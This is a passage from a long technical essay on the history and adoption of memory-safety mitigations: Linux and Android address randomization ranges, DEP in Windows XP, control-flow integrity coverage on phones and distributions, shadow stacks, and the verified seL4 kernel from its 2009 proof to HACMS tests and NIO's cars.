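Many servers are easier to attack because they handle each connection in a copy of the original process, and all copies share one layout, so an attacker can rule out each wrong guess. The probability of success within x guesses becomes P(x) = x / 2^N, where N is the number of randomized bits. With N = 8, the average falls to about 128 guesses, and 256 always suffice. Each wrong guess will probably crash a process, so PaX's author recommended pairing ASLR with a mechanism that detects and responds to repeated crashes, which PaX itself did not include.

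On 64-bit PCs, Linux by default uses 28 random bits to place the mapping area. That gives 268,435,456 possible positions spread over a terabyte, about a million times the 256 available in 2005. If an attacker makes one guess per second and the layout is randomized again before each guess, 256 guesses take a little over four minutes and 268 million take eight and a half years.

PaX's 16 bits for libraries on 32-bit machines were not enough to stop a determined attacker either. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham and colleagues (2004) broke into an Apache web server protected by PaX's ASLR in 216 seconds on average, without running any code on the stack. Someone replying on the Dailydave mailing list objected that the attack apparently ran over a local network, relied on Apache accepting 150 connections at once, and exploited a peculiarity of Apache's stack without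 which it would have had to guess another 24 bits. These objections to the 216-second figure are fair, but the result still supports Molnar's view that even a range of 256 megabytes would not stop a determined attacker. The standard kernel's version was much weaker, since at the same rate an attacker would have guessed its 8 bits in less than a second.

### Whether the range grew

Linux 2.6.12 (2005) shipped with van de Ven's randomization on by default, four years after PaX's first version. By May 2006 the stack's range had grown to 8 megabytes, or 19 bits, according to a message on the kernel mailing list, but the mapping area on 32-bit PCs still had a range of 1 megabyte. The sender was defending a patch that would have let administrators choose both ranges, and was running an ordinary Ubuntu laptop with PaX's ranges without trouble. However, larger ranges broke Oracle. Another developer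 replied that the setting did not need to be adjustable and should not be.

The 8 bits were still there in 2015, when most of the world's phones ran Linux as part of Android. Google researchers showed that they could exploit the Stagefright flaw in Android's media software by repeatedly guessing the library's position. The attacked process restarted every 5 seconds. In *add new /proc tunable for mmap_base ASLR*, Cashman (2015) of Google calculated that 128 guesses would take just over 10 minutes, and that 16 random bits would raise this to over 45 hours. The figure of 128 assumes that the layout stays the same; if each restart drew a new one, the average would be 256 guesses, or about 21 minutes. Cashman's change made the range adjustable, nearly ten years after the rejected proposal, but kept the old values as the new minimums, which Cashman gives as 8 bits for 32-bit PCs and 28 for 64-bit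 ones.

The range then shrank by accident when Linux 5.18 (2022) began aligning large files in memory to multiples of 2 megabytes to improve performance. An address aligned this way ends in 21 zero bits, compared with 12 for an ordinary page address, so nine bits are no longer random. In *ASLRn't*, zolutal reports that 64-bit systems went from 28 random bits to 19 for libraries of at least 2 megabytes on several of the most common file systems. On 32-bit systems, the whole 1-megabyte range fits between two multiples of 2 megabytes, so large libraries loaded at the same address every time.

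| Libraries on Linux, default settings | Random bits | Positions | Average guesses if the layout stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit PC, 2005 | 8 | 256 | 128 |
| 32-bit PC with PaX | 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| 64-bit PC | 28 | 268,435,456 | 134 million |
| 64-bit PC, large library, from 5.18 | 19 | 524,288 | 262,144 |
| 32-bit PC, large library, from 5.18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Linux distributions responded before the kernel developers did. In January, Steffens (2024) of Arch Linux wrote a patch, *Default to maximum amount of ASLR bits*. That June, Aquini (2024) of Red Hat proposed a build option that would do the same in the standard kernel but was off by default. Andrew Morton, the maintainer who handled the patch, asked why users should have to act to repair a broken protection, and the two agreed to turn the option on for 32-bit kernels. This raises the amount of randomization from 8 bits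 to 16, of which 7 remain after alignment, giving 128 possible positions. In July, Will Dormann posted tests to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024). They showed that an earlier fix had restored randomization for 32-bit programs on 64-bit systems, but that purely 32-bit systems with the fix still loaded a large C library at a constant address.

An arithmetic mistake also weakened address randomization on 64-bit MIPS processors, which are common in routers. Linux originally gave them a 256-megabyte range, which is 16 bits of randomness. When developers made the setting adjustable, they set the default to 12 bits, mistakenly believing that this was equivalent. In *Increase default mmap randomization bits for 64-bit* (March 2026), Zhang pointed out the mistake and proposed 18 bits.

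### DEP in Windows XP Service Pack 2

Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP in August 2004, while AMD and Intel were adding the missing page-level protection to their processors. The work began as a response to worms. Todd Wanke, who led it, recalls in an interview for Thurrott's *Programming Windows* that Slammer and Blaster had just struck and more attacks were on the way. The original plan was to turn on the Windows firewall and ship within about three months. Executives then asked what other problems they could solve, and the project took more than a year. Wanke dates the first conversations to June or July 2003, but Blaster didn't appear until August, so his memory of the sequence can't be exactly right.

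*Part 3: Memory Protection Technologies* (Andersen and Abella, 2004) describes four system-wide policies for Data Execution Prevention (DEP) in Windows. OptIn, the default, applies DEP to Windows' own system programs and any others that opt in. OptOut applies it to every program except those on an exemption list. AlwaysOn applies it to every program without exemptions, and AlwaysOff disables it.

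Microsoft had good reasons to start with OptIn. Programs that generate machine code while running, as many language runtimes do, crash under DEP unless they mark that code as executable. Old versions of ATL, a Microsoft library for building Windows components, failed to do this, so Windows detected and emulated the offending code under OptIn, but not under AlwaysOn. Under AlwaysOn, Microsoft's own Office programs could crash when they opened documents containing macros. To enforce DEP, 32-bit Windows also had to run the processor in a mode with larger memory-table entries. In that mode, some drivers failed or destabilised the system, and some test machines would not start. Microsoft limited the damage by having Windows ignore memory above 4 gigabytes.

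The OptIn default applied DEP to the kind of program Blaster attacked, a component of Windows. On a desktop machine, it would not have protected Microsoft's database software, which Slammer attacked, because that software was not part of Windows. Servers were better protected, since Windows Server 2003 used OptOut from its first service pack.

Machines with older processors got only what Microsoft called software-enforced DEP. It checked the routines that handle program errors, which attackers also often hijacked. Despite its name, it did not stop the processor from running data as code, though an owner who read that Service Pack 2 included DEP could easily have assumed that it did.

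Microsoft extended DEP in steps. It counted 305 programs that were opted in on XP and Server 2003. From Windows Vista on, developers could opt a program in by setting a flag when they built it. Later updates let a program turn DEP on while running and keep the emulation for old ATL code, and Internet Explorer 8 did so. By 2009, current versions of Acrobat, Flash, QuickTime and Java also supported DEP. But DEP became mandatory only for 64-bit programs, and OptIn is still the default for older 32-bit ones.

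Windows XP did not have ASLR, so return-into-libc attacks still worked against programs that DEP covered. Microsoft added randomization in Vista in 2006. According to the UT Austin slides, Vista randomized program addresses by 8 bits, the same amount that Linux had adopted for libraries a year earlier.

### When a weak first version paid off

Van de Ven's strategy worked for the stack, where the range grew 128-fold in 16 months, and it worked on 64-bit systems. Insisting on PaX's full range of 256 megabytes in 2005 would most likely have left the standard kernel with no randomization or with an option that few people used, because Torvalds had ruled that range out and Fedora had already retreated from 8 megabytes. Even a small range slowed the worms of the day.

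However, Moser was right about 32-bit libraries. Their randomization range stayed the same for at least a decade because increasing it would still have broken Oracle, and the same default applied to phones that would never run Oracle. The move to 64-bit processors strengthened both protections most. These processors had plenty of addresses, and developers had to rebuild their programs for them anyway, so a strict setting broke much less. A weak first version therefore seems worth accepting when the obstacle to a stronger one is likely to go away. Otherwise, the first setting may become permanent, so it helps to let each platform choose its own from the start.

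In 2005, the developers van de Ven and Molnar both said openly that the range was too small. The false confidence came later, among people less involved in the work who saw only that Linux had ASLR. The kernel's main switch for randomization has the same value whether a library has 268 million possible positions or one. Ubuntu, Fedora and Arch all shipped kernels in which large 32-bit libraries loaded at the same address every time, which anyone could have discovered by starting a program twice and comparing the addresses.

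## Turning an available option into real coverage: control-flow integrity

An attacker who learns where a program's code lies in memory can get past address randomization and non-executable memory. Control-flow integrity (CFI) restricts which code the program can run next, whatever the attacker knows. Windows has had a form of it since 2014 and Android since 2018. Yet in phone software from 2022 and 2023, it protected only a small minority of programs and libraries on most models, and almost none in Ubuntu and Debian.

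### The 2005 design

*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) assumes an attacker who can already change anything in a program's data memory. The attacker still cannot alter direct jumps, because their destinations are part of the write-protected code. Indirect jumps, which include function returns and calls through function pointers, take their destinations from a register or memory while the program runs.

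Before the program runs, a tool works out its control-flow graph, a map of all the jumps the program should be able to make. The tool writes a numeric label at every permitted destination of an indirect jump and inserts a check before each indirect jump. The check compares the label at the destination with the expected one and aborts the program if they differ.

Abadi and colleagues illustrate this with four short functions. Two of them, lt ("less than") and gt ("greater than"), compare a pair of integers. The function sort orders an array using whichever comparison function it receives as a pointer, and sort2 calls sort once with lt and once with gt. Because the call inside sort is indirect, lt and gt both begin with the label 17, and sort checks for that label before calling. Both may return only to the point just after that call, which is labelled 23. The sort function itself may return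 only to one of the two points in sort2 labelled 55. If an attacker replaces the pointer with the address of the C library's "system" function, sort doesn't find the label 17 there and the program stops.

The scheme needs non-executable memory, because otherwise an attacker could inject code that begins with the right label. The prototype ran on Windows XP Service Pack 2, which provided this. It rewrote compiled Windows programs in about 10 seconds each, without their source code. Standard benchmarks then took 16% longer on average and 45% longer in the worst case, well above the limit of about 10% that Szekeres and colleagues later gave for wide adoption.

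### Fine and coarse policies

The protection this gives depends on how many destinations share a label. If every function starts with the same label, the call inside sort can reach sort and sort2 as well as lt and gt, and in a real program it can reach thousands of other functions. Such a coarse policy still prevents jumps into the middle of a function, which some attacks need. But "system" is also a function, so a call to it may pass the check.

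The 2005 prototype was coarser than the example suggests. It let every indirect call reach any function whose address the program used as data, because it is impossible in general to work out exactly which addresses each pointer can hold. A compiler can do better by using the types in the source code. LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang, lets a call reach only functions whose parameters and result match the pointer's type. Under this rule, sort can call lt, gt and any other function that takes two integers and returns true or false, but not sort or sort2.

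Even a perfectly precise policy permits some attacks. An attacker who replaces the comparison function lt with gt makes sort put the array in the wrong order without failing any check.

### From the prototype to Windows and Android

No widely usable implementation followed for almost a decade. In *Twenty years later*, Houy and Bartel attribute this mainly to the overhead of researchers' custom versions. In 2014, Caroline Tice and colleagues, including Erlingsson, one of the 2005 designers, published versions for GCC and LLVM. That June, tmroeder's patch *Add Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity support* proposed checks before indirect calls in LLVM. GCC's version covers calls to C++ methods, but the standard compiler doesn't include it, so developers must rebuild GCC to use it. Houy and Bartel searched about 610,000 program files and found none that used it.

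Microsoft released its own version, Control Flow Guard, in November 2014. The compiler lists the functions a program may call indirectly. When Windows loads the program, it marks those functions in a bitmap with two bits for every 16 bytes of address space. The program then checks the bitmap before each indirect call. The check allows any marked function, so the policy for calls is about as coarse as the 2005 prototype's, and Control Flow Guard doesn't check returns.

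The coarse policy had one advantage, however: it tolerated C programs that call a function through a pointer of a slightly different type. Such calls usually work, but a type-based check ends the program. Microsoft later developed a type-based successor, eXtended Flow Guard, which stores a 64-bit number derived from a function's type just before the function. If the number doesn't match, Windows consults the old bitmap and may still allow a call to a function that has only the older protection, so old and new files can run together. In 2023 the successor was still available only in preview builds.

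Google chose LLVM's type-based version and turned it on for parts of Android, starting with version 8.1. Houy and Bartel describe what this required. The compiler has to process a whole program at once, which takes much more memory and processor time. Google's developers had to extend and patch LLVM's implementation to stop programs from crashing. Anyone using it must also maintain a list of exempt functions, such as those that call hand-written machine code. Clang's developers reported that the checks made the Chromium browser up to 15% larger.

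### Shadow stacks

A label check allows any permitted return, even if it is the wrong one for that call. In the example, an attacker could make the first call to sort return to the point after the second call, so sort2 would never sort its second array. A shadow stack prevents this by keeping a separate copy of every return address. Abadi and colleagues had already built one in software.

The program must keep writing to the shadow stack, so it cannot leave that memory read-only. Most software versions hide it at a random address, and an attacker who finds the address can change the copied return addresses too. PCs have a second weakness because the call instruction puts the return address on the ordinary stack, where an attacker may be able to change it just before the program copies it. Microsoft tested a software shadow stack, found both weaknesses and turned to hardware instead. LLVM's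 developers withdrew theirs for 64-bit PCs.

In 2005 Abadi and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect hardware support soon. Intel's processors have included a shadow stack since their 11th generation. The call instruction writes the return address to both the ordinary stack and the shadow stack, the return instruction compares the two copies, and ordinary instructions cannot write to the shadow stack. Most existing programs can use it without recompilation. ARM processors offer a different method, pointer authentication. The processor computes a short code from the return address, a secret key and the current stack position, stores it in unused bits of the address, and checks it before returning. This needs no second stack, but an attacker can sometimes reuse a signed address from another call made at the same stack position.

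Linux kernel 6.6 added support for Intel's shadow stack in ordinary programs. In September 2023, Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and Arch were already compiling their programs for it by default, but none of them shipped a kernel that could switch it on. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Security features status update* (2025) lists no new progress on protecting the kernel's own returns.

### Two counts of coverage

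A compiled program carries no flag showing whether it has LLVM's checks, so two research groups searched the files for traces of them. In *On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice*, Becker, Hollick and Classen (2024) examined two preview builds of Windows 11 and 33 Android images (complete copies of a phone's system software). The Android images contained more than 77,000 files. In each file, they looked for a function that LLVM adds to protected files so that other files can check calls into them. They excluded files written in Rust, a memory-safe language, and counted each program, library and kernel module (a part of the kernel that loads separately) individually.

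| Phone | Programs protected | Libraries protected | Kernel modules protected | All files together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi 13 | 47.9% | 65.2% | 100% of 270 | 65% |
| Google Pixel 7 | 7.3% | 16.8% | 100% of 241 | 29% |
| Samsung Galaxy S22 | 7.3% | 12.2% | 100% of 6 | 12% |
| Oppo Reno 8 5G | 6.3% | 8.3% | 0% of 9 | 8% |
| Vivo V25 | 5.8% | 6.8% | 0% of 10 | 7% |

The last column comes from the counts Becker and colleagues give for each type of file. On the Vivo phone, 94% of programs and 93% of libraries had no protection, and on early software for the older Galaxy S20, about 97% of programs had none. Coverage was not clearly improving. In Google's generic version of Android, the share of programs with protection rose from 4.9% in Android 10 to 9.3% in Android 14, while the share of libraries with protection fell from 9.2% to 8.0%.

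On Windows, only 2.63% of files were unprotected. Control Flow Guard alone protected 11.7%, and its type-based successor covered 85.7%. Microsoft controls both Windows and the compiler that builds it, which probably explains much of the difference. However, these were Microsoft's own files in a preview build, so the figures do not show how many programs from other companies are protected.

Houy and Bartel examined 51 Android and 51 Linux images. In Google's Android releases, the share of protected files rose from about 2.7% when CFI was introduced to 7% in Android 10, 20.1% in Android 11 and 28.7% in Android 13. Samsung's share was lower because Samsung added about a third more files, most of them unprotected. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, did no better than Google because it reused at least 84% of Google's files, with whatever protection they had.

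The 28.7% seems to conflict with Becker's results for the Pixel 7 because the two studies counted different things. Houy and Bartel pooled all files written in C or C++, apparently including kernel modules. Pooling Becker's counts in the same way gives 426 protected files out of 1,473, or 28.9%. Without the modules, the count is 185 out of 1,232, or 15%. Kernel modules may also explain part of the rise that Houy and Bartel measured, since Becker and colleagues found little change in the generic Android images, which contain no kernel modules. The 15% figure is more useful for judging how well a phone's ordinary programs are protected.

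The studies also disagree about shadow stacks, and pooling explains only part of this gap. Houy and Bartel found LLVM's shadow stack in 31.6% of files in Android 13. Becker and colleagues found it in nearly all the Pixel 7's kernel modules but in no programs and hardly any libraries, or about 16% of files overall. Their figure seems more reliable because they searched for a more specific instruction and checked samples by hand.

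Houy and Bartel report that 0.22% of files in Debian and 0.08% in Ubuntu used CFI in 2022. These figures may be too high, and the true share could well be close to zero. When Houy and Bartel tested their tool on 80,770 files from Linux releases older than LLVM's CFI, it wrongly flagged 110 (0.14%) as using it, all of them kernel modules. Most of the files it flagged in the newer releases also belonged to the kernel, yet Becker and colleagues found that neither distribution's kernel enabled CFI by default.

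### What one unprotected library does

With stack canaries, partial coverage gives partial protection. CFI does not add up in this way.

When a protected Android program makes an indirect call into a library, it has to check that the destination is a function of the right type. It looks up the destination in a table that records which library each address belongs to, then calls that library's own checking function. An unprotected library has no such function, so the table marks it as unchecked and every call into it is allowed, even one the programmer meant to go elsewhere.

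Suppose sort belongs to a protected program and the C library is unprotected. An attacker who overwrites the comparison pointer with the address of "system" now succeeds, because the program has no list of valid destinations in that library. The attacker can also jump into the middle of any function there, which even a coarse policy would have prevented. The library's indirect calls have no checks either, so the attacker can use them to jump back to any point in the protected program.

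Every protected program that Becker and colleagues examined depended on at least one unprotected library, and the C library was unprotected on every phone. On average, 85% of the libraries a protected program used were unprotected on the Pixel 7, and even on the Xiaomi 13 the figure was 76%. Becker and colleagues conclude that CFI brings practically no benefit until it is complete. That is a little too strong, because an attacker still has to find the unprotected library in memory, but address randomization creates that obstacle with or without CFI.

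LLVM's developers could have made protected programs block such calls, but then a program would have run only if all its libraries were protected. PointGuard had roughly that requirement, and its developers abandoned it. Allowing unprotected libraries let Google start with a few components, but this gave very little protection until the rest were protected too.

Newer code can create the same kind of gap. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026), in *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, describe an experiment in which rewriting parts of a CFI-protected C or C++ program in Rust made it possible to hijack the program again. Rust normally prevents memory corruption, so its compiler had added no checks to indirect calls. An attacker could use a flaw in the remaining C code to overwrite a function pointer that the Rust code then called.

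### The missing compiler

Most Linux distributions build their software with GCC, so they could not simply switch on LLVM's checks. The Linux kernel has supported LLVM's CFI for several years, and a faster version arrived in 2022 with Linux 6.1, but both required Clang. The faster version places a number derived from the function's type before each function that the kernel may call indirectly, and the caller compares that number with the one it expects. GCC and Clang also support simpler hardware checks, which require an indirect call to land on a special marker instruction. These checks accept any marked function, much like a policy with a single label.

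Kees Cook, who earlier brought the strong stack-canary option to the kernel, has been working to add the type-based check to GCC. *KCFI Comes to GCC* (Cook, 2026) gives the history. The first version went to GCC's developers in August 2025 and the fourteenth in July 2026. After the tenth, they told Cook to wait until GCC 16 was released, almost four months later. The patches add more than 6,200 lines, about three times as many as ProPolice, and roughly half the series is tests. They touch every stage of the compiler, from reading C types to producing instructions for four processor families, and reviewers tended to comment only on the part they knew. Cook also had to change Clang so that both compilers would compute the same number for the same type.

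In *Kernel control-flow-integrity support comes to GCC* (February 2026), Alden expected the feature to arrive in GCC 17. This would remove one obstacle for the kernel, but distributions would still have to turn the feature on, and it would not protect ordinary programs. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025) observe that developers lack guidance on applying CFI to real software. They offer a guide that matches LLVM's CFI checks to kinds of memory flaw, so that a project can add the checks one at a time.

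### Attacks that stay within the rules

Full coverage would still leave some attacks possible. For example, if a program stores a user's access rights in memory, an attacker who changes that value gains new rights without redirecting any jumps. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged such limits from the start. They examined some well-known attacks by hand and concluded that CFI would have stopped most of them, including the Blaster and Slammer worms. It would not have stopped the Nimda worm, which exploited a mistake in how the server read text to make it start a command shell. Later researchers showed that attackers can sometimes do serious damage using only permitted calls, even under a fully precise policy for function pointers.

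Defenders of CFI reply that it makes attacks harder. An attacker who can overwrite a function pointer could otherwise use much the same technique against many programs, but with CFI they have to find a useful permitted path in each one, and for some flaws no such path exists. Where type-based checks apply, they leave the attacker little choice. On both Android and Windows, most groups of permitted destinations that Becker and colleagues found had only one member.

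Erlingsson points to Apple, which has combined CFI with protections for the stack, the heap and individual pointers since 2019. Remote attacks that take full control of Apple's devices have since become rarer, and their market price has risen sharply. This is evidence for the combination more than for CFI alone, and it comes from one of CFI's inventors. But CFI can be worth having without stopping every attack, since leaving function pointers unchecked would give attackers back their easiest route.

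The objection about data matters most where coverage is nearly complete, as in Windows. But Erlingsson writes that using such protections is still "the exception, not the rule". On the phones that Becker and colleagues examined, an attacker did not need to change data, because any indirect call could still reach the C library.

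## When the protection requires a new system design: verified kernels

Canaries, address randomization and CFI make software flaws harder to exploit. The developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel, instead proved that its C code does exactly what a mathematical specification requires, which rules out buffer overflows and many other flaws. They finished the proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. seL4 has to run underneath all of a product's other software, much of which then needs rebuilding, so it can't be added to an existing product with a compiler flag. The Chinese carmaker NIO put seL4 into a mass-produced car in 2024, fifteen years after the proof. No major desktop or phone operating system uses it as its main kernel.

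### What the proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the functions that need full access to the hardware, such as switching between programs and passing messages between them. Drivers, file systems and network software run above it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that the kernel keeps and that grants particular rights to a particular object. An attacker who takes over a network driver gets only what that driver's capabilities allow.

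*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, small enough to make a full proof feasible. The kernel has two specifications, both more abstract than the C code. The abstract specification gives the effect of each operation. The executable specification, which a tool translated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, also gives the method. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any program that is ready to run or leave the processor idle. In the executable specification, the scheduler searches the queues from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first ready program. The C code does the same with pointers and linked lists.

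The proof shows that each level refines the one above it, meaning that the less detailed version allows everything the more detailed version does. The team defined which states of the two versions correspond, then showed that whenever the detailed version moves from one state to another, the abstract version can move between the corresponding states. Choosing the highest-priority ready program passes this test because the abstract specification permits any ready program. If the code could ever choose a program that was still waiting for a message, the proof would fail. Since the C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, the C code also refines the abstract specification.

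The proof holds no matter what the programs running on the kernel do, even if they send it malformed requests. It therefore guarantees that no program can crash the kernel, overflow one of its buffers or force it into an infinite loop.

In 2009 that guarantee depended on the assumptions that the compiler, the assembly code and the processor worked correctly and that the kernel managed the processor's caches properly. The team also left the 1,200 lines that start the kernel out of the proof, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. The specification could also be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say the proof shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the code and much easier to reason about.

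The 2009 proof also didn't show directly that seL4 keeps programs apart. The group later proved integrity (no program can change data without permission) and confidentiality (no program can learn data without permission). They also proved that the compiled kernel for one family of Arm processors matches the C code, so users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler. Heiser, Klein and Andronick point out in *seL4 in Australia* (2020) that the confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, through which a program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

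### The cost of the proof

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, including the Haskell prototype. The proof took about 20, of which roughly 9 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. Trustworthy Systems gives a total of about 25 person-years for everything, while Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, list 13 because they leave out the work on tools. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel and its proof to take 8 person-years, twice the standard cost-model estimate for an unverified kernel.

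The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 23 for every line of C. Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and work on a PC version had found before verification began in earnest. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or updates that someone had forgotten to make everywhere, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

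Most of the proof effort went into more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, a reference must always point to an object of the expected type. Because every operation has to preserve every invariant, the size of a later change is a poor predictor of the effort needed to re-verify it. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. A faster way of replying to messages affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke several invariants and took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original effort. At these rates, verifying Linux, which has tens of millions of lines and changes daily, was not a realistic alternative to writing a new kernel.

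The team also shaped seL4 to suit the proof. Its C code never takes the address of a local variable and never calls a function through a pointer, so CFI would have no such calls to check. The kernel keeps interrupts off during most operations and checks for them at a few chosen points. The proof covered only a single processor core because proofs about parallel code are much harder. Fisher and colleagues conclude from seL4 and similar projects that developers should write the code and the proof together rather than try to verify existing code.

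### Speed, teamwork and open source

In the 1970s, developers at UCLA simplified a kernel so much to verify it that it ran about ten times slower. The seL4 team gave speed and correctness equal importance. A microkernel's speed depends most on message passing, because drivers and services are separate programs that exchange messages constantly. A one-way message took 224 processor cycles in an optimised version of seL4. In OKL4, a similar kernel without a proof, it took 206 cycles with hand-written assembly code and 756 with ordinary C. In 2009 the proof did not yet cover the optimised code, but Fisher and colleagues report that the team later verified a fast version that took 227 cycles.

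*Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)* (Andronick, 2019) credits this to the way the group worked. Most of its projects included both operating-system and verification specialists, and both researchers and engineers. They sat close together, if possible on the same floor, so someone working on the proof could walk over and ask whether a change that made the proof easier would slow the kernel down. Everyone regularly gave talks that the other specialists had to be able to follow. An automated system kept the code and proofs consistent, and a change that broke a proof was not accepted until someone had repaired the proof.

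This account comes from an insider and has no comparison team, but the 2009 paper gives it some support. The first stage of the proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications. About half related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. Klein and colleagues write that they could not have finished in time without being able to discuss such changes with the kernel's designers, who could predict the effect on speed. A separate team given a finished kernel to verify could not have worked this way.

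The group released seL4's code and proofs as open source on 29 July 2014. Andronick considers the release important because moving to seL4 means redesigning a product, and companies wanted to experiment before committing. The release also let outsiders contribute the tools and libraries that a bare kernel lacks.

### What the HACMS attackers found

The largest early test of seL4 in existing products was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA from 2012 to 2017. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Professional attackers led by Draper Laboratory tested the vehicles before and after the programme's changes. At the start, they took control of the quadcopter in flight. In 2013 they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they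 liked.

Each aircraft ended up with two computers. The flight computer controlled the motors or rotors, and the mission computer communicated with the ground and handled the camera. On the helicopter, the original mission software was one large application running on Linux. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe in simplified form how Boeing's engineers moved it onto seL4:

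1. They put Linux and the application, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security but made the next step possible.
2. They split the software into two virtual machines, one for ground communication and one for camera-based navigation, and moved the network connection into a separate component. seL4 allowed only a few narrow channels between them.
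3. They replaced the virtual machine for ground communication with small programs that ran directly on seL4. They wrote the most critical ones in Ivory, a language that prevents memory corruption. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine, flaws included.
4. They assessed what an attacker could still do from each part. Someone who took over the camera software, for example, could send false data to the mission software, which checked that data before using it.

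The quadcopter's developers rewrote much of its software in Ivory and made it reject any message without valid credentials. In the first test after these changes, the attackers had six weeks and the full source code but could not break in by radio. seL4 did not contribute to this result, because the quadcopter did not yet run it.

The second test, about 18 months later, is more informative about seL4. The attackers again failed to break in remotely, but this time they also received administrator rights inside the Linux virtual machine, as if they had already broken in. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying but could not escape the virtual machine or disturb the flight. In February 2017 the team repeated this kind of attack on the helicopter in flight, with a safety pilot aboard, using malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attack compromised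 some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

DARPA writes that nobody has successfully hacked the system to this day. The attackers' final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the developers with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack but says that vulnerabilities remained. An aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in. A ground vehicle could be driven into obstacles because its software modelled its braking badly. In both cases the specification did not capture what people wanted. Other weaknesses involved radio communication, much of which the programme had excluded from the start, and users who overestimated what the tools guaranteed.

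The two accounts may be compatible, since DARPA is writing about the helicopter and Draper doesn't identify the aircraft. Draper attributes none of the remaining problems to a failure of seL4's isolation. But the result is narrower than "unhackable". *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that seL4 ran only on the mission computers. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof like seL4's. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

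### CSIRO's withdrawal and NIO's cars

Trustworthy Systems was by then part of Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Data61 set up the seL4 Foundation to fund and steer further development, and the Linux Foundation (2020) announced that April that it would host the new foundation. The seL4 Foundation has since become an independent non-profit association in Switzerland.

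In May 2021 CSIRO decided to disband the team. One reason it gave was that seL4 was now a "mature technology" with good support elsewhere. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, replied angrily in a blog post, *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (Heiser, 2021). He agreed that the kernel was good enough for real products but listed major gaps. The team had not finished verifying the mixed-criticality version, which is meant to guarantee processor time to critical tasks even when untrusted programs run beside them. It also had no complete solution to timing channels and had not verified a multicore version that kept seL4's speed.

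Later events support much of the list, although Heiser had an obvious interest in the team's survival. In 2020, Heiser and colleagues had expected to complete the mixed-criticality proof early that year. Leaders of the original verification founded a company, Proofcraft, in April 2021, and it completed the central part of the proof only in June 2026, and only for RISC-V processors (Proofcraft, 2026). But CSIRO was right that others would continue the work. The research group moved to the University of New South Wales, and the code and proofs were already open source.

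NIO had meanwhile started its own project, SkyOS, a family of operating systems for its cars, which Qu (2024) describes in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles*. One of them, SkyOS-M, uses seL4 and controls vehicle body functions. It entered mass production in September 2024 in the L60, a car from NIO's ONVO brand. The L60's adoption lag, counted from the 2009 proof, is fifteen years.

The figure of more than 600,000 vehicles in Qu's slides counts cars with any version of SkyOS, including the versions without seL4 that NIO had been shipping since 2022. SkyOS-M, the version with seL4, had been in mass production for about a month when Qu gave the talk in October 2024, so only a small part of the 600,000 can have had it. Even in cars that run seL4, the proofs may not apply, because they cover only certain combinations of processor and features.

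The number of those combinations is still growing. In August 2026, with funding from the NCSC, Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, the kind of processor in most phones. Two months earlier, it had removed a restriction that made this kind of protection awkward to use. Previously, developers had to set each group of programs' share of processor time when they built the kernel, and could not change it while the system ran. Now a system can use one schedule while starting up and another afterwards. For multicore processors, Proofcraft is working on proofs for a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

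The proofs also do not cover the whole kernel, which leaves people to check the rest in other ways. Version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, mainly fixes problems in unverified configurations and code. The seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic, the AI company, for reporting a number of these problems but does not say how Anthropic found them.

### Why seL4 is not a general-purpose default

A program compiled with canaries still runs on the same operating system and uses the same libraries. seL4 replaces the kernel that those programs and libraries depend on. It has no file system or network software, and it leaves memory management to the programs above it. Heiser and colleagues note that even a system in which one process just calls another needs about 50 kernel objects, which someone has to set up correctly. Tools now generate much of this setup, but they don't supply the missing services.

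NIO's developers had to build services for processes, memory, devices, files and networking, as well as monitoring tools and many of the standard functions that existing programs expect. The team grew from two or three people to about 40, and Qu says a shortage of developers with microkernel experience remains a problem. Forty people working for one year would exceed the roughly 22 person-years that seL4 and its proof had taken by 2009. A manufacturer therefore gets the proof for free, but the software above the kernel is expensive to build. Such software is still scarce. In November 2025, Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2025) announced a firewall built on seL4 as a proof of concept with very limited functions.

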